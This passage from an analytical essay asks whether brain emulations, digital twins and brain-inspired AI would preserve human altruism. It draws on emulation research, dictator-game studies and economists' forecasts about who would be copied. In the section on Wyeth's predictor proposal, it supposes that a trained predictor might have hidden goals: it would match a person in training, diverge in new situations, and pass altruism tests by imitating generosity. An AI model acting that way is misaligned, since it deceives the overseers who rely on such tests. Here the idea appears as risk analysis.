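| How easily each neuron fires | Little, since the images don't show the ion channels responsible |
| How connections change with experience | The results of past change, but not the rules |
| Neuromodulators and their receptors | Very little |
| Hormones and other signals from the body | Nothing |

These gaps matter even in a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring map predicted, because some of the chemicals that carry them spread outside the synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules whose effects last from seconds to hours.

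Nobody knows which of these details altruism depends on, or how precisely a copy would have to reproduce them. Leaving out the body could make a serious difference. If someone gives because another person's distress makes her stomach turn, a copy of her with a virtual body and no stomach might give less, even though it would still know that the other person was suffering.

Engineers might fill the gaps with averages, giving every cell of a certain type the receptor levels typical of humans. The copy could be a normal person, but if the original was unusually generous partly because her receptor levels were unusual, the copy would lose that part of her generosity. Averages work worst for people at the extremes, who are the people included in *p*.

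Expansion microscopy is a partial remedy. It swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its fine structure, and it preserves labels on particular proteins. Recordings made during life would also help, though nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

### How far emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their account below covers what researchers had mapped and simulated by autumn 2025.

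| Animal | Wiring | What simulations reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | Basic sensing and zigzag crawling |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of adult male and female brains | Responses of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing not yet fully checked | Eye control, holding position in a current |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
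| Human | About a cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

In the human sample, people had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 for each neuron they reconstructed. At that price, reconstructing a human brain, with some 86 billion neurons, would cost about $8.6 trillion.

The most publicised advance since then came in March 2026, when a company called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself, turning toward a smell and eating. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much of the brain model comes from an actual fly. The 2024 map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, supplied the connections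 and the number of synapses in each. A program predicted from the brain images which chemical each synapse uses. The modellers gave every other parameter, including the threshold at which a neuron fires, a single value for the whole brain.

That simple model does surprisingly well. When researchers switch on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, much as it does when a real fly lands on something sweet. Some of the model's predictions about the neurons in between held up in living flies, and others failed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon took the brain model from a 2024 paper and, when it made its announcement, hadn't released the new part, which connects the brain to a body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

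Larger simulations exist, but they don't copy an individual brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on a Japanese supercomputer. Its makers built it from databases of mouse cell types and connections, so it could not have kept any particular mouse's temperament. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, which differs from copying one person's brain.

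Specialists are fairly optimistic that human brains will eventually be emulated. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, whose author also co-wrote the 2025 report on emulation, argues that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust published an estimate of up to 17 years, with at least $7 billion for checking the tracing alone. *Building Brains on a Computer* and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both predict the first human emulation within the next few decades.

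Nobody has tested whether emulation passes on any value. There is no human emulation to test, and the fly model represents what flies in general do. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave out whether personality would survive. An early test could use mice. Researchers would measure how readily individual mice worked to earn a reward for a cage-mate, scan their brains, and check whether the emulations ranked the same way in helpfulness.

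### Clever copies that care less

A copy could lose concern for strangers and stay good at its job if the error affected only the weight it gave to other people. Suppose someone takes on a task whenever

*w* × *R* > *C*

where *R* is the reward, *C* is the cost of the effort and *w* is the weight she gives to whoever receives the reward. She gives herself a weight of 1 and a stranger 0.6. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the reward is 10 and the cost is 4, she will do the task for herself, since 10 is more than 4, and for the stranger, since 6 is too. If a copying error cuts the stranger's weight to 0.3, the copy will do the same task for itself and refuse to do it for the stranger. It will be no worse at chess, contract law or looking after its own interests.

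The brain seems to contain something like *w*. In *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023) found that activity in regions involved in social decisions tracked how much people valued others' welfare. They attribute altruists' unusual generosity to how those regions represent that value.

Asking the copy whether it is altruistic would be a poor test, because it would remember every donation its original had made and might sincerely describe itself as generous whether or not it still was. Asking whether it would kill one person to save five would be worse, because damage to the prefrontal cortex can make people more willing to say yes. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people. The donors were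 more likely to agree that everyone's welfare matters equally, but no more willing to accept harming some people to help others. Both attitudes might be called utilitarian, but a copy could become more willing to accept such harm while losing the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally.

Better tests would let the copy choose whether to give up something it valued, such as money or computing time, when it believed nobody would find out. Testers could offer it the same task for its own benefit and for a stranger's, as Lockwood and colleagues did, to separate indifference to others from laziness. They should also vary the social distance between the copy and the recipient. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* covered 347 extraordinary altruists, including 27 who had won medals for heroic rescues, and found that their generosity declined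 less with social distance than other people's did.

Comparing one copy with its original would prove little. With a retest correlation of 0.55, two scores from the same unchanged person typically differ by almost a full standard deviation, so a real loss of half that size would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Averaging over about 30 pairs of originals and copies would usually reveal it. Testers could also run one copy repeatedly from the same saved state. They couldn't do that with the original, and if brains are scanned only after death, testers would have to finish all her tests while she was alive.

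### How errors would change the number of altruists

How imperfect copying changes the share of altruists depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. The table uses the earlier top-1% standard, and its error sizes are invented. In the random-error rows, some copies are kinder than their originals and some are less kind, but the overall spread of generosity stays the same.

| Copying error | Strong altruists whose copies still qualify | Strong altruists among all copies |
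|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% |
| Random, *q* = 0.95 | 67% | 1% |
| Random, *q* = 0.8 | 37% | 1% |
| Every copy 0.25 SD less altruistic | 50% | 0.5% |
| Every copy 0.5 SD less altruistic | 24% | 0.24% |
| Every copy 1 SD less altruistic | 4% | 0.04% |

Random errors would seriously threaten a plan to copy one particular altruist. Even at *q* = 0.95, the copy of a typical member of the top 1% would have a one in three chance of falling below the top 1% threshold. Across a whole population, random errors would do little harm, because some copies of ordinary people would turn out kinder than the originals and replace the altruists lost. An error common to all copies, such as a missing hormone, would have nothing to offset it. With *p* at 1% and the other middle values from the first illustration, a loss of half a standard deviation would cut the altruistic share through copies from 0.2% to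 0.06%.

A shared error could also make copies kinder, as damage to the side of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to do. A gain of half a standard deviation would raise the proportion of strong altruists from 1% to 3.4%. If a gain and a loss of that size were equally likely, the expected proportion would be 1.8%, higher than with perfect copying. Careless copying would still be unwise, because an error large enough to change altruism could easily damage other things. A loss also seems more likely than a gain, because most of the injuries and diseases described here made people care less about strangers.

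## What is lost when the copy is partial

Nobody can test a human emulation for generosity yet, but researchers have made partial copies of thousands of specific people and compared them with the originals. These copies are language models supplied with what each person said about themselves. They give an early idea of how much altruism is lost when a copy uses no data from the brain. Later partial copies might be trained on recordings of a person's brain activity, or use the brain's general design without copying anyone in particular.

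### Imitating people from interviews

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would. Researchers usually make one by pasting what they know about the person into the model's prompt and telling it to imitate them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life, work and politics. The participants then answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, including the dictator game. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games so the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were.

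The first analysis used a model called GPT-4o. The table gives results from a revised version with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the twin had to reproduce | Twin given only facts such as age and sex | Twin given interview and surveys | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and political attitudes (same answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
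| Choices in five economic games (average error, from 0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The better-informed twins came fairly close to people's own consistency on attitudes and personality, but the extra information didn't help with the games. Guessing that every participant would play like the average one gave an error of 0.28, about the same as the twins'. In the dictator game, reading the interview reduced GPT-4o's average error from 26% of the money to 23%. Claude Opus 5.5's error was 19% with either the interview or only the basic facts.

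One reason is that people rarely say anything relevant in the interviews. No participant said how they would play, and a model that searched the interviews found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews capture how people see themselves better than how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. They suggest also asking people how they would divide hypothetical sums between themselves and someone else.

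In the GPT-4o version, twins based on interviews reached 0.66 of people's own consistency in the games, a more encouraging figure that *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) repeats. (With Claude Opus 5.5 it is 0.48.) But the 0.66 comes from correlating each person's five choices with their twin's. If a woman gave away 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% in the five games, and her twin gave 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation would be perfect even though the twin was far more generous than she was.

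### Telling generous people from mean ones

A more useful test is whether more generous people have more generous twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations of this kind in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The researchers gave each twin its original's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then asked both the same new questions. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. Twins given only 14 demographic facts reached 0.15, and the best of several other models and settings reached 0.23.

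Peng and colleagues also measured accuracy, meaning how close each answer was to the original's. Twins scored 74.8% with the 500 answers, almost the same as the 74.6% they scored with demographic facts alone. Random answers scored 62.9%. Accuracy can stay the same while correlation changes. Suppose one person gives away 20% of her money and another gives 40%. Twins that both give 30% are each wrong by 10 points. Twins that give 30% and 50% are also each wrong by 10 points, but they preserve the difference between the two people.

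The twins did better than average on questions about pro-social issues and worse on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others. Many questions about generosity fall into both groups, so it's hard to say from these results how well a twin would match its original's altruism.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got a much higher correlation, 0.59 at best, with twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. The 183 test questions came from the same survey as the hundreds of other answers supplied for each person, so some of the missing answers were probably easy to infer. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on entirely new studies, which is closer to what a copy would face in an unfamiliar world. The German twins were also more accurate when the model was given a raw record of someone's answers rather than a written summary of the person, presumably because a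 summary drops some of the oddities that make people differ.

### How a best guess loses the altruists

Digital twins vary less than people do. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers had a narrower spread than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On the attitude questions in Park and colleagues' study, twins given only basic facts had 70% of the human spread, and twins given interviews and surveys had 87%. Park and colleagues also trained a model on other participants' answers and choices. It had the smallest error in the economic games, 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

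Peng and colleagues attribute the narrowness to the influence of the underlying model. All the twins share one model and differ only in the text they receive, so where the text doesn't settle a question, they give the answer the model would give for anybody. The twins' answers were closer to those of a twin with no personal information than to those of their own originals. Park and colleagues found the opposite on attitudes, using Claude Opus 5.5 and richer data, so better models and more information do reduce this effect.

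However good the model is, though, its best guess about an unusual person is less extreme than the evidence, just as a retest tends to be less extreme than a very high first score. If the evidence places her *z* SD above the average for generosity, and evidence of this kind has a correlation of *ρ* with people's true generosity, the guess with the smallest average squared error is

best guess = *ρ* × *z*

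The standard deviation (SD) of the guesses is therefore *ρ* times the human one. If *ρ* is 0.8, a copy is above the top-1% line only if the evidence places the person more than 2.33 / 0.8 = 2.91 SD above the average. On a bell curve, about 0.18% of people are that far above it.

The maker could instead add random variation until the copies differ as much as people do. Each copy would match its original less closely, but these errors would change which copies are generous without changing how many, so 1% would still be strong altruists. The table compares both methods. The 0.8 is invented, and 0.3 is a rough figure for today's twins after allowing for noise in people's own answers.

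| Value of *ρ* | How the maker builds the copies | Strong altruists whose copies still qualify | Strong altruists among all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Best guesses | 12% | 0.18% |
| 0.8 | Variation added back | 21% | 1% |
| 0.3 | Best guesses | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.3 | Variation added back | 2% | 1% |

If *ρ* is 0.3, fewer than one in a hundred trillion best-guess copies would be a strong altruist. Real twins vary more than best-guess copies do, probably because some of their variation comes from stereotypes or noise. But anyone who judges copies by their average error will tend to prefer best guesses, and so will tend to remove the most generous people unintentionally.

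If 0.18% of copies are strong altruists and the other inputs keep their middle values from the first illustration, the altruistic share that passes through copies is about 0.045%, compared with 0.2% before. This probably exaggerates the harm, because the measure counts only large givers. If every copy's giving moved a fifth of the way toward the average, total giving would stay the same, but the sacrifices that only unusual people make would disappear.

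### Language models in the dictator game

The calculation assumes that copies shift toward the human average, but language-model twins shift toward their underlying model, which may behave more or less generously than people do.

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, had language models play the dictator game. They also tested whether each model picked the larger payoff when there was no second player, because a model that gave money away might only be indifferent to money. The models that did worse on this test were also less likely to share. One model, text-davinci-003, shared considerably more with another AI than with a human or a charity, which in a person would look like altruism toward one's group.

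A few words in the prompt can completely change how much a language model gives. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), GPT-3.5 consistently gave nothing when its instructions described it as selfish or competitive, but did give when they described it as cooperative. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave more after the experimenters induced something like sadness, while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent. People's moods also affect how much they give, but few people stop giving entirely because someone calls them selfish.

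These games are also much weaker evidence of altruism than the same games with people. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to divide $100 and print a single whole number. The model can't spend what it keeps, so it sacrifices nothing by giving.

Researchers disagree about whether the models are too generous or too selfish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier work, some of which found simulated players more cooperative and altruistic than real ones. Peng and colleagues' twins were also more willing than their originals to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. In Park and colleagues' games, however, the twins too often chose whatever earned them the most money, and the interviews didn't correct this. The separately trained model instead contributed too much. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*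 (2026) argues that people and language models play standard games differently, and that neither newer models nor different prompts have removed the differences.

The number of altruists depends heavily on whether the copies' average altruism is above or below people's. If the copies have 0.8 times the human spread and their average is 0.47 SD higher, 1% of them are strong altruists, the same share as among people. If their average is 0.47 SD lower, only 0.02% are. In the first case, the far future might get as much altruism as exact copies would have provided, but much of it would come from how a company trained its model. The next version could easily be different, and every twin that ran on it would change at once.

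The models also become more deterministic as they become more capable, according to the review of behavioural games. More capable models might therefore make twins more alike in traits that the text about a person doesn't specify, often including generosity.

### Learning a mind from brain recordings

People's accounts of themselves capture only a little of their minds, and brain recordings could fill in some of the rest. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes training a program to predict what a person will do from her situation and detailed measurements of her brain and body. If the training works, the program would behave as an emulation of her would, without anyone slicing her brain. Wyeth mainly wants an AI that would serve the person it was modeled on, but a program that predicted everything that person did would also predict what she gave to strangers.

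But a good predictor need not share the aims of the person it predicts. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such a program to an alien actress playing a human role, and argues that she would have to be smarter than the human. Suppose a woman agrees to a request for money 30% of the time. A program that works as her brain does can imitate her by running once and acting on the result. A predictor's task is harder because training scores it on the probability it gave to what she actually did, so it has to estimate the 30% itself. If it could only do this by simulating her repeatedly, it would need more than 200 runs to get within about three percentage points. For something as rare as giving a kidney to a stranger, it might need hundreds of thousands.

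Training would therefore favour a program that found a cleverer method, and that program might have goals of its own. It could give exactly what the woman would give in every training situation and then behave quite differently in a new one. The tests suggested earlier for emulations would be less reassuring here, because a predictor might pass them by working out what a generous person would do.

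Wyeth accepts that prediction is harder than imitation, though he thinks it's unclear whether the program would have any goal beyond predicting well. He proposes making prediction easier. If a person's next action followed with certainty from the state of her brain, one run of a faithful simulation would predict it, and a cleverer program would have no advantage. Detailed brain recordings bring the problem closer to that case, but they also create a shortcut, because the program could detect that she has just decided to give without learning how she reached the decision. To make the program work out more of her thinking itself, Wyeth would give it older and older recordings as training went on. He would also start with an untrained program, because a large language model might already be smarter than the person it was learning to imitate.

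Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is the outside world. The program's inputs have to include everything around the person that affects what she does, or it will have to learn to predict her surroundings as well as her mind. That calls for a very carefully controlled environment, and he isn't sure how hard one would be to build. Such an environment would provide little data about altruism, because she would meet few strangers in need there. The program might become very good at predicting how she solves puzzles but have almost no evidence of what she would sacrifice for someone she had never met.

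Wyeth suspects that imitation by very large neural networks is not safe by default, and his plan depends on a better theory of how they behave in situations outside their training. The plan also needs recordings far more detailed than anyone can make of a living human brain. Still, recordings could capture something that interviews miss, since activity in some brain regions tracks how much a person values someone else's welfare.

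### AI that borrows the brain's design

Brain research could produce useful AI long before it produces an emulation. The cortex, for example, seems to repeat similar circuits many times, so engineers might work out how it learns while still knowing little about the smaller, more varied structures that regulate emotion. A company could then build a capable machine without waiting to understand those structures. Many people who worry about advanced AI would welcome faithful emulations but fear the research that leads to them, because they expect it to produce brain-like machines with human abilities and no human feeling.

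Part of this worry is that engineers who don't know how some part of the brain works can train a substitute until the whole system performs well. Finding a substitute that works is much easier than finding the mechanism the brain uses, and an engineer would notice a failure to plan or learn sooner than a lack of concern for strangers. A machine might closely resemble a person for half a minute, then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect. The worry is weaker if emulation arrives all at once, but that seems unlikely because brain scanning and cell modelling have improved gradually and unevenly.

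Machines of this kind are not copied from a particular person whose altruism they could keep or lose, so they would mostly affect *c*, by doing work that altruistic copies might otherwise have done.

Engineers could also try to copy the parts of the brain that make people care about others. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), Zhao, Feng and colleagues built a small network of simulated neurons based on one account of how empathy works.

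1. When the agent is in distress, neurons that represent the emotion become active at the same time as neurons that represent its outward expression.
2. The connections between them grow stronger, so the agent comes to link the expression with the emotion.
3. When it sees the same expression in another agent, its own emotion neurons become active too.
4. Those neurons suppress simulated dopamine neurons, and the change in dopamine drives the agent to learn actions that relieve the other's distress.

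Zhao and colleagues tested the agents in a rescue task, in a game where self-interest conflicted with the common good, and with robots. The agents interrupted their own tasks to help another agent in distress, even when doing so left them worse off. The researchers could raise or lower the agents' empathy by adjusting a group of inhibitory neurons, and the more empathetic agents sacrificed more.

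So a partial copy of the brain can include something that works like empathy, at least in very simple settings. This only partly answers the worry, because the designers decided in advance to write a priority for altruism into the agents' feedback, whereas the hope for emulations is that kindness would be copied along with the rest of the person. Empathy also may not lead to impartial altruism. Zhao and colleagues note that in people it can favour relatives and members of one's own group. The effective altruists described earlier gave a lot to strangers without being unusually empathetic.

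A company whose machines kept interrupting their work to help strangers could turn their empathy down, and it would have a financial reason to.

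## Who would be scanned and copied

A perfect copy of an ungenerous person would also be ungenerous, so the altruism of a population of copies depends on who the originals were. They need not be typical people. A law firm that needs a thousand lawyers today must hire a thousand different people, because even the best lawyer can work only so many hours a week. If the firm could copy lawyers, it could fill every position with copies of the best one it can get. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, Hanson argues that the most skilled emulations could be just as plentiful as any other kind. Skill would then earn little extra pay, so employers would also hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

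### A thousand clans

Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Everyone would know these clans by single names, such as "John", and the clans would discriminate against rarer ones. He compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he put the number of originals at a few hundred, out of perhaps ten billion people available for scanning. Even a thousand would be one in ten million.

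The forecast assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Hanson briefly considers alternatives, including laws that restrict copying and a world with many more successful clans. He also expects the first people scanned to gain an advantage from being first. He advises anyone who wants to found a large clan to be very productive when the technology arrives, or to be at the ideal young age and show great promise. The winners would therefore be the best people available early on, though not necessarily the best overall.

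Hanson uses research on what makes workers productive to predict that copies will tend to be smart, persistent, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable, emotionally stable, married, religious and early risers. His list doesn't include concern for strangers. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld tries to work out how such selection would affect compassion and related values, and makes points suggesting both kinder and less kind copies.

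- Smarter people tend to be more cooperative, patient and law-abiding, and more favourable to trade with foreigners.
- Most copies would be at the age of peak productivity, around 40 to 50 or older, and people of 50 tend to support war less than younger people do.
- Workaholics tend to be men, so most copies might be male.
- Employers would favour people willing to create copies that exist only briefly. Such people might come to think that the clan matters morally and the individual copy doesn't.

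Women give 0.16 SD more than men in the dictator game, so an all-male population would be about 0.08 SD less generous than an evenly mixed one. If strong altruists are defined as the most generous 1% of the mixed population, they would make up only 0.8% of the all-male one.

Oesterheld warns that arguments like his should shift probabilities by a few percentage points at most. Someone who thought it 50% likely that copies would be more compassionate than people might move to 52% after reading one such argument, but shouldn't move to 80%. He is cautious partly because he also wanted to say something about civilisations other than ours. He also expects more regulation than Hanson does, and regulation could prevent employers from choosing freely.

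### Would employers copy the docile?

Caplan and Hanson disagree more basically about what employers would want. Caplan (2016), an economist and colleague of Hanson's, expects most emulations to be effectively slaves, because humans will at first control which brains they copy and can pick docile ones. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he asks why the people scanned wouldn't be the most "robot-like", workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. In a further post on Econlib (2016), he argues that Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that economics has no simple standard theory of that.

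Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with threats of pain. Workers have varied widely in how submissive they were and how long they worked. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most productive people he knows aren't robot-like at all, and asks Caplan for evidence that robot-like workers do better in modern jobs.

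Docility is different from altruism, and Caplan's scenario would be bad for the altruistic share even if the docile people were also kind. According to Hanson, Caplan thinks humans would own all the wealth and emulations none. Even very altruistic emulations couldn't fund anything, so the share would depend on the humans' generosity.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had a related worry. In his review of the book, he predicted that competition would strip copies of love, leisure and everything else that didn't serve the task at hand. Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that many apparently wasteful traits help people work. Breaks raise productivity, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and workers who build relationships often do better than those who only finish their tasks. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, is the sort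 of person an emulation economy would want to copy. In 2023 Alexander wrote that he had given a kidney to a stranger. One case can't establish a correlation between productivity and altruism, but it shows how an employer looking only for output could pick an unusual altruist by accident.

An employer who picks people for their output has no obvious reason to care how they feel about distant strangers, as long as it doesn't interfere with the job. So selection would affect impartial altruism mostly indirectly, through traits that tend to accompany it.

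### What generous people earn

Hanson's expectation that productive people are agreeable seems to conflict with evidence on pay. Agreeableness, one of the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality, is a tendency to be warm, trusting and inclined to go along with others. Thomas Ng and colleagues pooled earlier research in 2005 and found that more agreeable people tended to earn slightly less (a correlation of about −0.10 between agreeableness and salary). In 2012 Timothy Judge and colleagues reported that men with below-average agreeableness earned about 18% more than other men, while the difference among women was about 5%.

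However, pay doesn't always reflect productivity. Agreeable people may do equally good work but accept the first salary they are offered. An employer choosing whom to copy might see that as an advantage.

Leadership researchers similarly distinguish between getting a position and performing well in it. Judge and colleagues pooled studies of personality and leadership in 2002, and Karen Landay and colleagues pooled studies of psychopathic traits and leadership in 2019.

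| Trait | Correlation with becoming a leader | Correlation with leading well |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Psychopathic traits | Slightly positive, below 0.1 | Slightly negative |

Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare found the same pattern within companies in 2010. Of 203 managers and executives whose employers had picked them for development programmes, about 4% met the usual cut-off for psychopathy, compared with roughly 1% of the public. Managers with more psychopathic traits got better ratings for communication and strategic thinking but worse ones for teamwork and overall performance. The managers were not chosen at random, and 4% of 203 is only eight people. If the figure applied to the originals of Hanson's thousand clans, about 40 clans would be made up of copies of psychopaths.

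Employers of emulations might be harder to charm. Caplan suggests that they could make a few dozen copies of a candidate, give them strong incentives and see what they achieve. If so, candidates would be selected more for doing the work well than for impressing a promotion committee, which should help agreeable candidates and hurt psychopathic ones. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubts that such tests would reveal much unless tasks were uniform and stayed that way. A copy running at a thousand times human speed lives through nearly three years between daily inspections, long enough for a manipulative manager to cause trouble.

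Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues reported in 2020 that selfish people in American and European surveys earned less than more generous ones, and that moderately generous people earned the most. The same year, Cameron Anderson and colleagues followed up people who had taken personality tests at university or business school more than a decade earlier, and found that the selfish and combative ones had gained no more power at work than anyone else. Daniel Spurk and colleagues had earlier found that, among Germans early in their careers, those with more psychopathic traits had lower salaries but narcissists had higher ones.

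These results are easier to reconcile if agreeableness and generosity are partly separate. Someone can negotiate hard for a high salary and then give a lot of it away. The pattern in Eriksson and colleagues' data also suggests that the relationship between generosity and income isn't linear. If income peaks at moderate generosity, the highest earners could include few very selfish or very generous people.

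Cooperation has the clearest link with ability. Garett Jones compared experiments at American universities in which students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Students cooperated about 5 to 8 percentage points more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average entrance-exam score. But cooperating in a repeated game is usually in a player's own interest, so this result is better evidence of altruism toward people who return it than of concern for strangers who never can.

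### One in a million

Suppose employers choose the most productive person in every million, and call the correlation between productivity and impartial altruism *ρ*. If both traits follow a bell curve, the people chosen are on average 4.95 SD above the mean for productivity, so

average altruism of those chosen = *ρ* × 4.95 SD

A correlation of 0.1 between altruism and the trait used to choose people for scanning would raise the chosen group's average altruism by half a standard deviation, while hardly changing how much its members differ from one another. Such a correlation accounts for only 1% of the variation between people, and no manager would notice it among her staff. The correlations below are invented for illustration.

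| Correlation between productivity and altruism | Strong altruists among those chosen |
|---|---|
| +0.2 | 8.6% |
| +0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0 | 1% |
| −0.1 | 0.23% |
| −0.2 | 0.04% |

Choosing one in ten million, as Hanson's figures imply, makes little further difference. The results for +0.1 and −0.1 become 3.6% and 0.20%.

If altruistic clans are as large and as rich as the others, the factor *k* in the formula for the altruistic share would be about 3.3 for a correlation of +0.1 and 0.23 for −0.1. With *p* at 1% and the other inputs at their middle values, the share that passes through copies would be roughly 0.7% with the positive correlation, 0.05% with the negative one, and 0.2% with none.

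The measured correlation of −0.10 between agreeableness and salary doesn't justify using the pessimistic row, because agreeableness is only loosely related to impartial altruism. If the two traits correlated at 0.2 (an assumption), and agreeableness were the only link between pay and altruism, then pay and altruism would correlate at −0.10 × 0.2 = −0.02, and strong altruists would make up 0.8% of those chosen. Intelligence, patience and other traits could easily have larger effects, in either direction. Existing research can't establish whether *ρ* is positive or negative, and it provides little evidence about one-in-a-million people, whom ordinary surveys almost never include.

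### A hundred founders or a thousand

Percentages also hide the role of luck when there are few originals. If a fraction *a* of candidates are strong altruists, and each founder is an independent draw, the chance that none of *n* founders is one is

chance of none = (1 − *a*)ⁿ

| Strong altruists among candidates | None among 100 founders | None among 1,000 founders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 79% | 10% |
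| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3.3% | 4% | Practically zero |

If 1% of people are strong altruists, a thousand founders would usually include between 4 and 16 of them. With a hundred founders, there is more than a one in three chance that none would be a strong altruist, so no later copy would descend from one. Founders also wouldn't be chosen independently. If most came from the same few firms and universities, they might be similarly generous or ungenerous, which would make extreme outcomes more likely.

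A thousand founders offer much less safety if a few clans supply most of the copies. Suppose ten equally large clans make up 90% of all copies, and the other 990 share the remaining 10%. The thousand founders will almost certainly include a strong altruist, but the chance that none of the ten big clans has one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Altruistic clans would then typically account for only about 0.1% of copies. In the other 10% of cases, at least one big clan would be altruistic, and each such clan would account for 9% of copies.

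The average over all these cases is still 1%, the same as with equal clans, but the outcome now depends more on luck. A standard way to measure this kind of concentration is to square each clan's share of the population, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. For these thousand clans the result is about 12, so they protect against bad luck roughly as well as 12 equal clans would.

### Volunteers, the rich and the state

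Employers could only copy people whose scans they could get. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to come from people at the peak of their careers, who have a lot to lose. People who think the copy would be someone else would have a strong selfish reason to refuse. Those who agree might be dying, convinced that they would wake up as the copy, or willing to die for what the copies could do.

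The closest comparisons suggest that different kinds of people would volunteer. Abigail Marsh and colleagues found that people who signed up to be deliberately infected with the coronavirus to speed up vaccine research were more altruistic than a comparison group. People who pay to have their bodies frozen after death, in the hope of being revived, are mostly men and presumably very keen to go on living. Destructive scanning might attract both groups. Once scanning became harmless, it could also attract people who don't care what happens to a copy because they don't regard it as themselves, and their copies might be just as indifferent to one another.

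The rich could pay for their own scans and leave their copies money to invest. Those copies could own a disproportionate share of resources, so the generosity of the rich might matter more than that of the best workers. Psychologists disagree about whether richer people are more or less generous. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2010 that people of lower social class were more generous, but Martin Korndörfer and colleagues found mostly the reverse in much larger surveys five years later. In a 2015 experiment, Dutch millionaires in a dictator game gave an average of 71 out of 100 euros to a stranger with a low income. That's far above the 28% typical of such games, although 100 euros is a small sum for a millionaire.

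A government would probably begin with people it trusted, such as soldiers, officials and scientists with security clearance. Such people may be exceptionally willing to make sacrifices for their country without caring much about foreigners, so state selection could make altruism toward one's own group common but do little to raise *p*. A democratic government could also hold a lottery among its citizens, which a private employer would have little reason to do.

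Hanson expects later scans to come from the young, who learn better. Oesterheld points out that this could favour ruthless countries and the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely than other children to be psychopathic. If 1% of parents are psychopathic and are twenty times as willing as other parents to sell a scan of their child (an invented figure), they would supply about 17% of the children scanned. Most of those children might be kind, but a rule that depended only on parental consent would still favour psychopathic parents. A young child also has no record of sacrifice that anyone could check.

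### Choosing people for their character

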